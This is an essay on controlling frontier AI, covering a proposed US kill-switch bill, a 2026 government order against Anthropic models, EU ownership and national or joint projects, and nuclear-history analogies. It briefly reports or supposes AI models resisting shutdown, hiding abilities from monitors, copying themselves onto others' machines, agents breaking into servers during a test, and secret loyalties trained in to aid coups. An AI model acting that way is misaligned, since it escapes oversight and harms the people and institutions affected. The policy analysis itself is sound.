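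The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the US Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to cut off users, stop running a model or shut it down entirely, without the government taking any ownership. The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in the House of Representatives in July. It covers models that took more than $100 million of compute to develop, if the company sells access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

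Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents would include a model causing ten deaths or $100 million of damage without anyone intending it. They would also include a model resisting a shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitors or pursuing a goal nobody had given it, even if it caused no damage. This would let the Secretary act on an early warning. The company would have to obey the order while it appealed.

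The definition exempts anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a cybersecurity test, so OpenAI could argue that the law would not have applied to them. The government would presumably answer that breaking into another company's servers is not part of a test. The orders listed in the bill also concern models that already exist, although a determined Secretary might try to stretch the wording to cover a training run.

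A company that defied an order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, or about $222 million a day, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*, so the largest fine would take only about 9% of that. The Attorney General could also go to court, and few companies would defy a judge. A model that had copied itself onto other people's machines might be harder to deal with. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety company Apollo Research, says no technical measure can guarantee that a kill switch would work in that case, according to Head Topics' *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny*, a summary of a Guardian article.

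### The order of June 2026

Lieu bases much of his case for the bill on an order the government issued without it. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of American export controls in this way.

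Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Two weeks later, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exports of the models no longer needed a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Customers regained access to both models on 1 July.

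The government and the company disagreed about the danger. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that other companies' models could find the same minor software flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this account, and its letter gave no details that would allow others to check it. Anthropic did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law set out a fair and open process. Lieu similarly complains, from the government's side, that officials had to improvise with a trade rule and had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

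For other democracies, the problem went beyond the order's poor drafting. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but the order cut Britain off without warning, as Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* pointed out. British voters can't remove the officials responsible. Something similar happened in 1946, when an American law ended wartime atomic cooperation with Britain.

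Americans lost the models only because Anthropic couldn't tell who was American. If it finds a way to check nationality, a future order could cut off everyone except Americans. The domestic complaints that helped end this order might then never come. Fortune (2026) described the possibility of another shutdown as a risk to Anthropic's share sale. A foreign hospital or bank that depends on the models also faces the risk of another shutdown.

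An ally's own kill switch would do little about this. The British government rejected one in September, partly because developers could build and host the same model elsewhere, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. A country with no frontier AI company can turn a model off at home, but it can't keep a model running if Washington wants it shut down.

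### Could the European Union buy its way out?

Daalder suggests that the European Union own Anthropic, which would give a public authority outside the United States control of a frontier company, though he calls the idea "outlandish". He hoped Amodei would offer the company to the EU instead of listing its shares, but the listing went ahead on 19 November. By the end of that day, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026).

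The EU's annual budget is about €190 billion, or roughly $220 billion at $1.15 per euro. The last row of the table adds a 30% premium because buyers of listed companies usually have to pay more than the market price.

| Price of Anthropic | Billions of dollars | Years of the entire EU budget |
|---|---:|---:|
| Private funding round, May 2026 | 965 | 4.4 |
| Share sale, November 2026 | 1,500 | 6.8 |
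| Close of first trading day | 1,750 | 8.0 |
| Close plus a 30% premium | 2,275 | 10.3 |

The EU would have to borrow the money. Even without a premium, it would need about €1.5 trillion, nearly twice what it could borrow for its pandemic recovery fund. All 27 members had to ratify that borrowing. At 3% interest, the new debt would cost about €46 billion a year, a quarter of the EU's annual budget. Profits might offset some of that, but the EU would also take on Anthropic's compute commitments, which are about four times that budget.

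Buying half of the shares would be cheaper but might not bring control, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to choose directors. The US government also reviews foreign purchases of sensitive companies and could block the sale. It probably would, since it did not let foreigners use Fable 5 in June. Even if it allowed the sale, Anthropic's staff and offices in San Francisco would remain under American law, and a Commerce Department letter could still keep the EU from using its own model. For a small fraction of the price, Europe could build data centres and bargain for a guaranteed right to run the models in them, although it would have no say over training.

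### One national project

The United States could go beyond shares and kill switches and move all frontier AI work into a single national project. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. One reason to agree with him is security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the research organisation RAND's finding that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from determined states without the government's help. The government could provide that help without owning the companies, but a single project would leave it fewer sites to guard.

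A national project would also end the race between American companies. Suppose the leading company is one month ahead of its nearest American rival and six months ahead of the best Chinese company. It can spend about a month on extra safety work before it loses the lead. If the American companies merged, they could spend nearly six months and still be ahead of China. This is probably the best argument for a national project, but the people in charge might use the time to extend the lead instead of improving safety.

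One project would also make it clear who is responsible. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, Congress gives a board of technical experts the power to approve or refuse the training of new models. Engineers as well as leaders can trigger an emergency pause, and no stage begins until the team has made a positive case that it is safe. Dangerous findings would go quickly to senior leaders through a channel modelled on a Cold War alert system, which cut the time for urgent intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI, but she warns that a careless project could harm national security more than the present arrangement does.

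The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that nationalisation would replace competition with reviews and licences, and lead to political favours. The argument about competition won't persuade people who want progress to slow down, but the one about favours is harder to answer. Whoever decides who gets access to the country's only frontier model can reward friends and punish critics without breaking any obvious rule.

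*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar and published by the research group Forethought, describes how AI could help a leader seize power. Today such a leader needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed within days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need their cooperation. The paper identifies three dangers: AI systems loyal to a leader instead of the law, secret loyalties that someone trains into a system and inspectors miss, and exclusive access to capabilities that would help in a coup.

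Today's systems can't replace an army, so this remains a forecast. The risk also applies to company executives, who could train a secret loyalty into a model more easily than a president could. But a national project would create exclusive access by design and put the best AI under the person who commands the armed forces. The paper recommends training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties and sharing access among several institutions. A national project could adopt all of these measures, but a president who controlled it might be able to drop them.

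The last objection is that Beijing would probably see an American national project as a weapons programme, and one with far more compute than any single company. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's leaders to prepare for sabotage and threats of military action. China may already assume that American companies work for the state, in which case the change would matter less. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) concludes that centralising could improve or worsen both security and the international race, but would clearly concentrate power. That seems right, so the case for a national project depends heavily on trust in the government that would run it.

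### How much would joint control help?

The strongest reason to prefer joint control is that national control would leave allies dependent on the government that held the AI. To end that dependence, allies would need their own copy of the weights and the compute to run it, as well as a vote. If the weights and data centres were all in the United States, the Commerce Department could cut off its partners with another letter, whatever the agreement said. But every extra copy gives thieves another target, so joint control would give up some of the security that makes a single project attractive.

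Joint control would also make a coup harder if officials from several countries could inspect the training and audit the models. A president could throw the foreign inspectors out, but everyone would then know that something was wrong. This protection works best when the partners are healthy democracies with different parties in power. It does less for people outside the group, because the members could agree to dominate them.

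The other problems would remain under joint control. A jointly owned monopoly, perhaps on the model of the satellite consortium Intelsat, would lose the benefits of competition just as a national one would. China might find an alliance of ten countries more threatening than one country. If the governments jointly licensed several companies instead, they would preserve some competition, but the companies would still race each other to some extent.

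Joint control would be worse in an emergency, since ten governments can't debate for a week while AI agents spread across the internet. The members could let any one of them halt a model at once, but then Washington could repeat what it did in June, this time with its partners' permission. They could reduce that danger by making a halt lapse after seven days unless most members confirmed it. One government could still stop a runaway system, but an order like June's would have ended eleven days sooner if most members hadn't supported it.

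## How was nuclear technology divided between companies, governments and allies?

Governments don't let companies own nuclear weapons, as Daalder says, but companies have helped make them since the Second World War and have owned power reactors since the 1950s. The United States also gave its allies some control over its nuclear weapons, though usually less than they wanted.

### From state monopoly to private fuel

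The United States began with a state monopoly. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the owner of all fissile material in the country, meaning enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. The AEC also owned every plant that could produce enough of this material for a weapon within a reasonable time. Companies could still mine uranium but needed a licence to sell it.

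After long debate, Congress chose a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), over the military to make nuclear weapons, according to Davis's *GOCO History in DOE*. The president appointed its five commissioners with the Senate's consent, and they could make bombs only with his approval, which they had to obtain at least once a year. The AEC also had to keep the eighteen members of Congress on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed".

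Congress gave up much of the government's monopoly in 1954. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute the change more to the Cold War than to a shortage of electricity. Officials feared that countries that needed electricity would turn to the Soviet Union if it won the race to build civilian reactors. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies own reactors with a licence from the AEC, but the government still owned the fuel. A company needed a permit to build a reactor and then a licence to run it. An AI law could similarly require one permit before a training run and another before release.

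The AEC had to promote the nuclear industry as well as regulate it, and the two jobs soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of power companies applied to build an advanced reactor within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside experts reported that they didn't have enough information to be sure it would be safe there. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners approved construction three to one. They refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to the Joint Committee only on condition that it stay confidential. The reactor's fuel partly melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt. A government that owned half of Anthropic and also licensed its training runs would have a similar conflict of interest.

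The Joint Committee's chairman, Clinton Anderson, responded by attaching reforms to a bill the AEC badly wanted. The reforms would make the experts' reports public and require a public hearing on every reactor application. The bill became the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited what reactor owners would have to pay after an accident. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, and General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant unless the government provided more. Congress added $500 million, a figure Walker and Wellock say Anderson chose rather arbitrarily.

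Today the industry provides the cover itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 large reactors share the bill, up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion. Congress would decide whether victims received any more than that. For an American accident involving three reactors, like the one at Fukushima in 2011, compensation would be limited to $47.8 billion, while the damage in Japan exceeded $90 billion. Critics therefore call the limit a subsidy. Supporters say the Act gives victims a secure source of compensation. No American accident has yet exceeded the private insurance.

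AI companies are raising enormous sums without a limit on their liability, so Congress has no obvious reason to offer them one. Making the companies share the cost of an accident would be more useful, because it would raise more money for victims than one company could pay and give the companies a reason to watch each other. If Anthropic and Google had to pay for part of the damage from an OpenAI accident, they would want to know what OpenAI was testing.

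In 1964 Congress let companies own nuclear fuel. President Johnson, in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964), said that compulsory federal ownership no longer suited a growing civilian industry. The *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) preserved the Atomic Energy Commission's power to regulate the fuel. A company could now own both a reactor and the uranium inside it, but it still needed a licence to run the reactor. This is evidence that a government can control AI companies without buying them.

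### Companies in the bomb plants

The government kept ownership of nuclear weapons, but private organisations did most of the work. During the war, the University of California ran Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, and the chemical company DuPont ran the plutonium works at Hanford. At Los Alamos, the government owned the site and equipment while the university provided the managers and employees, according to *Historical perspective*, a short account of such contracts. The telephone company AT&T later ran the Sandia weapons laboratory until Lockheed Martin took over in 1993. The Department of Energy, which inherited the weapons plants, spent almost $19 billion on 22 of these contracts in the 2015 fiscal year, according to GAO's *Actions Needed to Strengthen Acquisition Planning for Management and Operating Contracts* (2016).

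Congress wanted the AEC to hire highly capable companies and universities to carry out its mission, as the U.S. Department of Energy's *Management and Operating Contracts Guide* explains. The 1946 Act required those producing fissile material to accept frequent inspections, obey the AEC's safety and security rules, and get its approval before hiring subcontractors.

These conditions didn't guarantee good oversight. In 1989 FBI agents raided Rocky Flats, a government-owned factory near Denver where the aerospace company Rockwell made plutonium parts for bombs. Rockwell later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine. The Department of Energy had supervised Rockwell for years and paid it performance bonuses. Both wanted the bombs on schedule, and secrecy made it hard for anyone else to see what was happening.

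A government could run an AI project in the same way, by owning the weights and data centres while engineers from Anthropic or OpenAI trained the models. It could stop a training run because it owned the equipment, and would be less likely to lose staff than if it made them all civil servants. But officials would depend on the contractor to explain what a model was doing, so they would need their own experts. Those experts shouldn't report to the people responsible for finishing the model on time.

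### How Britain lost its veto

The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) gave Britain a formal veto over American use of the bomb. British scientists had led the field in 1941, but by early 1943 the Americans were spending far more than Britain and had cut back the information they shared with it. Churchill asked for cooperation to resume that February, according to the U.S. State Department's *List of papers*. He and Roosevelt signed the agreement in August. Each country promised not to use the bomb against third parties, or share information about it with them, without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree on the work and divide scarce materials. Churchill had to let the president decide how much Britain would share in the commercial benefits after the war.

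Britain consented to the use of the bomb against Japan in July 1945. By then the Americans had the bombs and the aircraft, so a British refusal might not have stopped them. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) had also provided for full collaboration to continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries decided to end it.

Congress ended wartime nuclear cooperation with Britain through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act prohibited the Atomic Energy Commission from giving fissile material to any foreign government. It also banned exchanges of information on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The Act exempted treaties that the Senate had approved and agreements that Congress approved later, but the Quebec Agreement was neither. Roosevelt had signed it in secret, and most members of Congress had never heard of it. Churchill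 later said that Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's sponsor, had told him there would have been no Act if he had seen the agreement. The British government did not publish the text until 1954.

Senior senators were appalled to learn in 1947 that Britain could veto America's use of its own atomic bomb. Britain needed American economic aid, and in January 1948 it gave up the veto in return for some technical information. Allies who want a lasting say over American AI should therefore get it written into a statute or a treaty that the Senate has approved. Congress would then know about the commitment from the start, though it could still repeal the statute.

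### How NATO shared American weapons

The 1954 Act allowed atomic cooperation with other countries and with a "regional defense organization", which in practice meant NATO. Later in the decade, the United States began to place nuclear weapons with its allies under dual-key control. Britain had sixty Thor missiles with American warheads, and launching one took a British and an American officer, each with a key, so either government could refuse. Elsewhere in Europe, allied pilots trained to drop American bombs that American soldiers guarded.

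The American veto over those bombs was weaker than it looked. In 1960 members of the Joint Committee visited European bases and found allied aircraft on alert, loaded with American bombs, with a single American sentry beside them who could have done little if a pilot had taken off without permission. In *A Constructed Peace* (1999), the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that President Eisenhower tolerated such loose control because he wanted the Europeans to have nuclear weapons of their own. Kennedy did not want this, and in 1962 he ordered that the weapons in Europe be fitted with locks that would open only with an American code.

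The allies' veto had a different weakness. Britain could block the launch of a Thor missile in Lincolnshire, but it had no say over a missile in Montana. Likewise, a German key to a model running in Frankfurt wouldn't stop the Americans from using another copy in Virginia.

In the early 1960s the United States proposed the Multilateral Force, a fleet that NATO members would own together. It would have had 25 ships carrying a total of 200 nuclear missiles, each with a crew from several countries so that no single government could take control of a ship. The United States mainly wanted to give West Germany a part in nuclear decisions without it getting its own nuclear weapons. The United States would have kept a veto over firing the missiles, and the other main participants would probably have had one too.

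To test the plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet, a mixed crew served on an American destroyer for more than a year, with less friction than there was between their governments. France refused to join the fleet, Britain proposed a different force, and the Soviet Union objected to any German role. Many members of Congress disliked giving up control of the warheads, which would have required a new law. President Johnson stopped pressing for the fleet in December 1964, and the end of the plan made the Non-Proliferation Treaty easier to negotiate.

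The plan offered West Germany a poor bargain. It might have paid about 40% of the cost for a right to stop the fleet from firing, with no such right over the much larger American arsenal. So many vetoes might also have made the fleet less frightening to Moscow. Vetoes would do less harm in a joint AI project, because a training run the partners can't agree on would just be delayed. The delay might still do serious harm if China didn't wait.

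NATO settled for a committee, the Nuclear Planning Group, which the allies created in December 1966. In it, defence ministers discuss nuclear plans and the circumstances in which NATO might use the weapons. Every member except France now takes part, but none can use the group to veto an American launch. The United States had promised in 1962 to consult its allies before using nuclear weapons if time and circumstances permitted, but the president would decide whether they did. Still, the group gave the allies information they had lacked and a chance to argue about plans before a crisis.

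### Euratom's ownership of civilian fuel

Euratom, which six European countries created by treaty in 1957, came closest to shared ownership. Under the treaty, Euratom owns the civilian fissile material in its member states, but the companies that buy it may freely use and consume it. Euratom's supply agency has the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts, so it could in principle block a purchase, but power companies usually negotiate their own contracts and the agency co-signs them. The treaty exempts material for defence, so Euratom had no power over the plutonium in French bombs.

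Euratom gets more of its power from inspections than from ownership. If a company breaks the rules, the European Commission can take away its nuclear material or put the company under outside management for up to four months. The Commission put a German fuel manufacturer under outside management in 1990, after it mistakenly sent enriched uranium to the United States. No single government could have vetoed that decision. A joint AI authority could have similar powers over companies' compute without owning any of it.

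### Was any of this democratic?

Voters and most of their representatives had little part in these decisions. Congress paid for the wartime bomb project, which cost about $2 billion, but only a few of its leaders knew what the money was for. When Senator Harry Truman began asking about one of the plants in 1943, the Secretary of War persuaded him to stop. In Britain, Prime Minister Clement Attlee and five other ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb. They did not tell the full Cabinet, and Parliament found out sixteen months later.

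The Joint Committee was a partial exception. Its members had access to secrets, and Anderson used its power over legislation to force the AEC to be more open. But the committee also pressed for faster reactor construction and more weapons, and other members of Congress had to trust it on matters they couldn't examine themselves. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

Congress had even less control over the use of the weapons. The 1946 Act required the president's consent to make bombs but set no rules for using them (The President and the Bomb, *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*). After the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his permission. The armed forces took custody of most of the weapons under Eisenhower, but they could still use them only with the president's authority, which he could delegate. A president today can order a nuclear attack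 without the agreement of Congress, the Secretary of Defense or any ally.

The best argument for letting the president alone order a nuclear strike is that a Russian missile could arrive within thirty minutes, leaving Congress no time to vote. But the president can also start a nuclear war when nobody has attacked, and Congress may then have plenty of time. Ted Lieu, the congressman behind the AI Kill Switch Act, has been trying since 2016 to pass a bill that would require Congress to declare war before the president can use nuclear weapons first, but it has never passed. The political theorist Robert Dahl argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that Americans had left decisions about nuclear weapons to a small group of guardians and had never really controlled them.

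The need to act quickly is a better reason to let one official stop an AI system than to let one official start a training run. Companies plan large runs months in advance, so a legislature has time to set conditions and allies have time to object.

### How weaker allies gained influence

Britain regained American nuclear cooperation after building its own weapons. It tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958, Congress amended the law so that the United States could share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. The British bomb and the Soviet launch of Sputnik had both made Washington more willing to cooperate. The amended law rewarded allies for developing nuclear weapons, which American policy was supposed to discourage. If Washington shares frontier AI only with allies that are already close to building it, more of them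 will try to build it.

Other allies had influence because the United States needed their territory. In 1979 NATO decided to put 572 new American missiles in five European countries. The Dutch government, facing large protests and a divided parliament, delayed its final decision until 1985. Two years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to abolish such missiles, before any had arrived in the Netherlands. The Dutch could keep the missiles out of their country, although they had no vote on whether an American president could start a nuclear war. They have similar influence over AI because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips.

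## Why did the 1946 plan for international ownership of atomic energy fail?

In June 1946, the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs if an international authority took control of atomic energy in every country, including the Soviet Union. Congress was then finishing the Atomic Energy Act, which restricted the sharing of atomic information even with Britain. Ten of the twelve countries on the United Nations (UN) commission that considered the American plan voted for it, but the Soviet Union did not, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

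### Why inspection would not be enough

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) worked out the reasoning behind the offer in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. It is named after Dean Acheson, the State Department official whose committee appointed the five consultants who wrote it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants and ran a public power authority. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, and the other three were business executives.

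The consultants first tried to design an inspection system but gave up. Producing nuclear electricity and building a bomb require most of the same steps. If countries could own the plants and had only to promise not to make weapons, inspectors would have to work out what each owner intended. The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to watch people as well as instruments, and track where scientists and perhaps even students were working.

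They also doubted that good engineers would want to work as inspectors. Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind the people they inspected, and they could not search for a type of factory they had never heard of. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would also have a reason to cheat.

The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN. It would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do safer work under licence, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine. Uranium was well suited to control because nobody could make a bomb without it, and geologists thought rich deposits formed only in special conditions.

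Under this plan, nobody would need to prove a violator's intent. Only the Authority could mine uranium, so anyone else's mine would break the rules. A law against unlicensed AI training runs above a certain size would have the same advantage.

The Authority could not have defended a plant against the government of the country where it was located. The consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones to use. This might have deterred a seizure, but it would also have left several countries able to build a bomb quickly if the system collapsed.

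The plan also relied too much on "denaturing", mixing reactor fuel with another form of the same element to make it useless for bombs. Critics questioned this at once. On 9 April the government announced that a group of leading bomb scientists had met to assess the method, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call denaturing speculative and say that history has not borne it out. That is fair for plutonium, but diluted uranium does need more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb.

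### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. He kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies, as Zaidi and Dafoe explain.

Baruch's most controversial change concerned punishment. In his speech of 14 June, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council could normally veto such measures, but Baruch wanted no veto in atomic matters. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could build a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. Without a veto, however, the Soviet Union could expect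 to lose any vote about its own conduct, because it had few allies on the Council.

Baruch also said that the United States would stop making bombs, and dispose of its existing ones, only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place. The consultants had left that timing to negotiators, but had said that the Authority's first job must be to get control of raw materials. The Soviet Union would thus have to let foreigners survey its uranium while American factories were still producing bombs.

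Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (United Nations, 1946). According to a press report, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violators. Only the United States had any stocks to destroy. Gromyko later said that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but he insisted on keeping the veto, so the Soviet Union could have blocked any sanctions against itself. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that he thought the Americans had "greatly exaggerated" the importance of inspection.

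The two delegations spent much of the summer arguing about the veto. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace all thought this was a waste of time. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the other countries would have to decide whether to go to war, and a vote at the UN would make little difference. They were probably right, but Baruch had told the American public that the veto was vital, which made it hard for him to compromise.

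At the end of December the UN commission approved the main points of Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union said it abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history. By early 1947 the plan had failed, though the talks continued. In 1948 the United States proposed suspending the commission's work. In the UN Security Council, Dmitry Manuilsky of Soviet Ukraine accused the United States of trying to wreck the General Assembly's resolutions against atomic weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly dissolved the commission in January 1952.

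### Who would go first?

Each government wanted the other to take the first big risk. The table shows what each would have had if one side went first and the other did not follow.

| First move | What the United States has | What the Soviet Union has |
|---|---|---|
| The United States scraps its bombs and stops making them | No bombs, but the knowledge and factories to make more; a shrinking army in Europe | A larger army in Europe and a secret bomb programme |
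| The Soviet Union admits surveyors and stops work on a bomb | Its bombs, plus a map of Soviet uranium and atomic plants | No bomb and few secrets |
| Neither moves | A monopoly until 1949, then an arms race | Its own bomb in 1949, then an arms race |

Each side preferred doing nothing to going first and having the other fail to follow, and this would have been true even if both had wanted the finished agreement. Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have left after the survey having given up very little.

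The United States could have taken the first step more safely than the Soviet Union. It could always build more bombs, while the Soviet Union could not take back the locations of its uranium mines once it had revealed them. Washington might, for example, have kept its existing bombs and stopped making new ones for a year. The pause would have mattered to American generals, who had fewer than twenty bombs in 1947 and were relying on them while troops went home, but it would have been a much smaller risk than disarming.

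Negotiators often handle this problem by dividing an agreement into small steps that both sides take together. The State Department had tried something similar in December 1945, with a plan that let one stage begin before the previous one was complete. Secretary of State James Byrnes took the plan to Moscow but left out key passages on the stages. This upset Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back.

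Small steps were hard to design in 1946 because the two sides had such different things to give up: the United States its bombs, and the Soviet Union its secrecy. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed Soviet targets to American bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival.

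### Competing explanations

Stalin's determination to have a bomb was probably enough to defeat the plan by itself. He committed the Soviet Union to building one after August 1945, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Papers from Stalin's archive support this less directly. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, they show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that most of these papers concern the last three months of 1946, so they reveal less about what Stalin might have accepted in 1945.

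American leaders also wanted to keep their lead during the transition. They needed the bomb to deter a Soviet attack on Europe, and many expected the monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both good uranium and the industry to use it. In 1948, a year before the Soviet test, he called the contest an "oxcart-versus-automobile situation". The consultants were more cautious and expected other countries to change the situation profoundly within five to twenty years, but even five years was too long an estimate. If American officials had known they had only three years, they might have offered more for an agreement.

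Mistrust made the American and Soviet governments less willing to take risks. They were already quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and news of a Soviet spy ring broke early in 1946. But even on better terms, each would have had reason to fear cheating, because its security would have depended on what the other did next.

Secrecy distorted the American debate, but lack of information was not why Stalin rejected Baruch's plan. Many Americans believed in a single "atomic secret" that the Soviet Union could steal or be given, which made any exchange of information look like surrender. Acheson's committee estimated that the disclosures needed for the talks would save a rival at most a year in a five-year bomb programme. The American government had already published a semi-technical account of how it built the bomb, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation.

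Domestic politics only partly explains the plan's failure. Truman picked Baruch as negotiator to please Congress and soon regretted it, and scientists who might have improved the plan were busy fighting for civilian control of atomic energy at home. But even a better negotiator would have had to ask Stalin to open his country to inspectors and give up his bomb programme.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think that clearer and better-informed policy would probably not have saved the plan. Success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in late 1945, equal military power on both sides or leaders who worried much more about an arms race. This seems right, although nobody can test it, and they acknowledge that historians know much more about American decisions than Soviet ones.

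Historians still disagree about how sincere the American offer was. The usual view is that Baruch wanted a deal, but only on terms that required the United States to give up little. Shane Maddock considers Baruch's plan an obvious propaganda ploy. Historians also disagree about whether the discovery of Soviet spying changed American policy, and whether Roosevelt would have done better had he lived. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko think that Truman was at first more willing to cooperate with Stalin than Roosevelt had been at the end of his life.

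### Lessons for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI policy. Several of them treat 1946 as evidence that a frightening technology can briefly make radical plans respectable. They are right that the United States officially proposed to hand its most powerful weapon to an international body, but much of the support was shallow. Baruch gave up on international control once the Soviet Union rejected his terms. Today's politicians may likewise endorse joint control of AI and then drop it when they see what they would have to give up.

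In a 2025 study for RAND, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Hatz reports their conclusion that rivals can't be expected to see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's advantage in AI. Wallace's complaint about the two cards shows that even a member of Truman's cabinet saw the problem at the time. Washington's refusal to accept Gromyko's plan, which would have removed the American advantage first, also supports their argument.

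But unfairness doesn't fully explain the Soviet refusal, because Stalin would probably have rejected a fairer plan too. If Washington proposed to freeze AI training while American companies were ahead, Beijing would have good reason to refuse. A fairer offer would at least show whether Beijing objected to the terms or to any limit at all.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that because spies got into even Los Alamos, AI companies can't leave safety research until just before they build very powerful systems and count on secrecy to keep rivals far behind. He is right that secrets leaked, and Stalin decided to copy the American way of making a bomb. But the Soviet Union still needed four years after Hiroshima to build one, and spent much of that time finding uranium and building reactors. An AI developer that stole a rival's model weights could skip most of the equivalent work if it already had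 enough compute.

The consultants concluded that inspectors must understand a technology as well as the people they inspect do. That still seems right, and it means that a government can't supervise frontier AI with auditors who have never trained a model. Their claim that inspection was hopeless while countries owned dangerous plants has held up less well. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nationally owned plants since it began work in 1957, with some serious failures but also a good deal of success.

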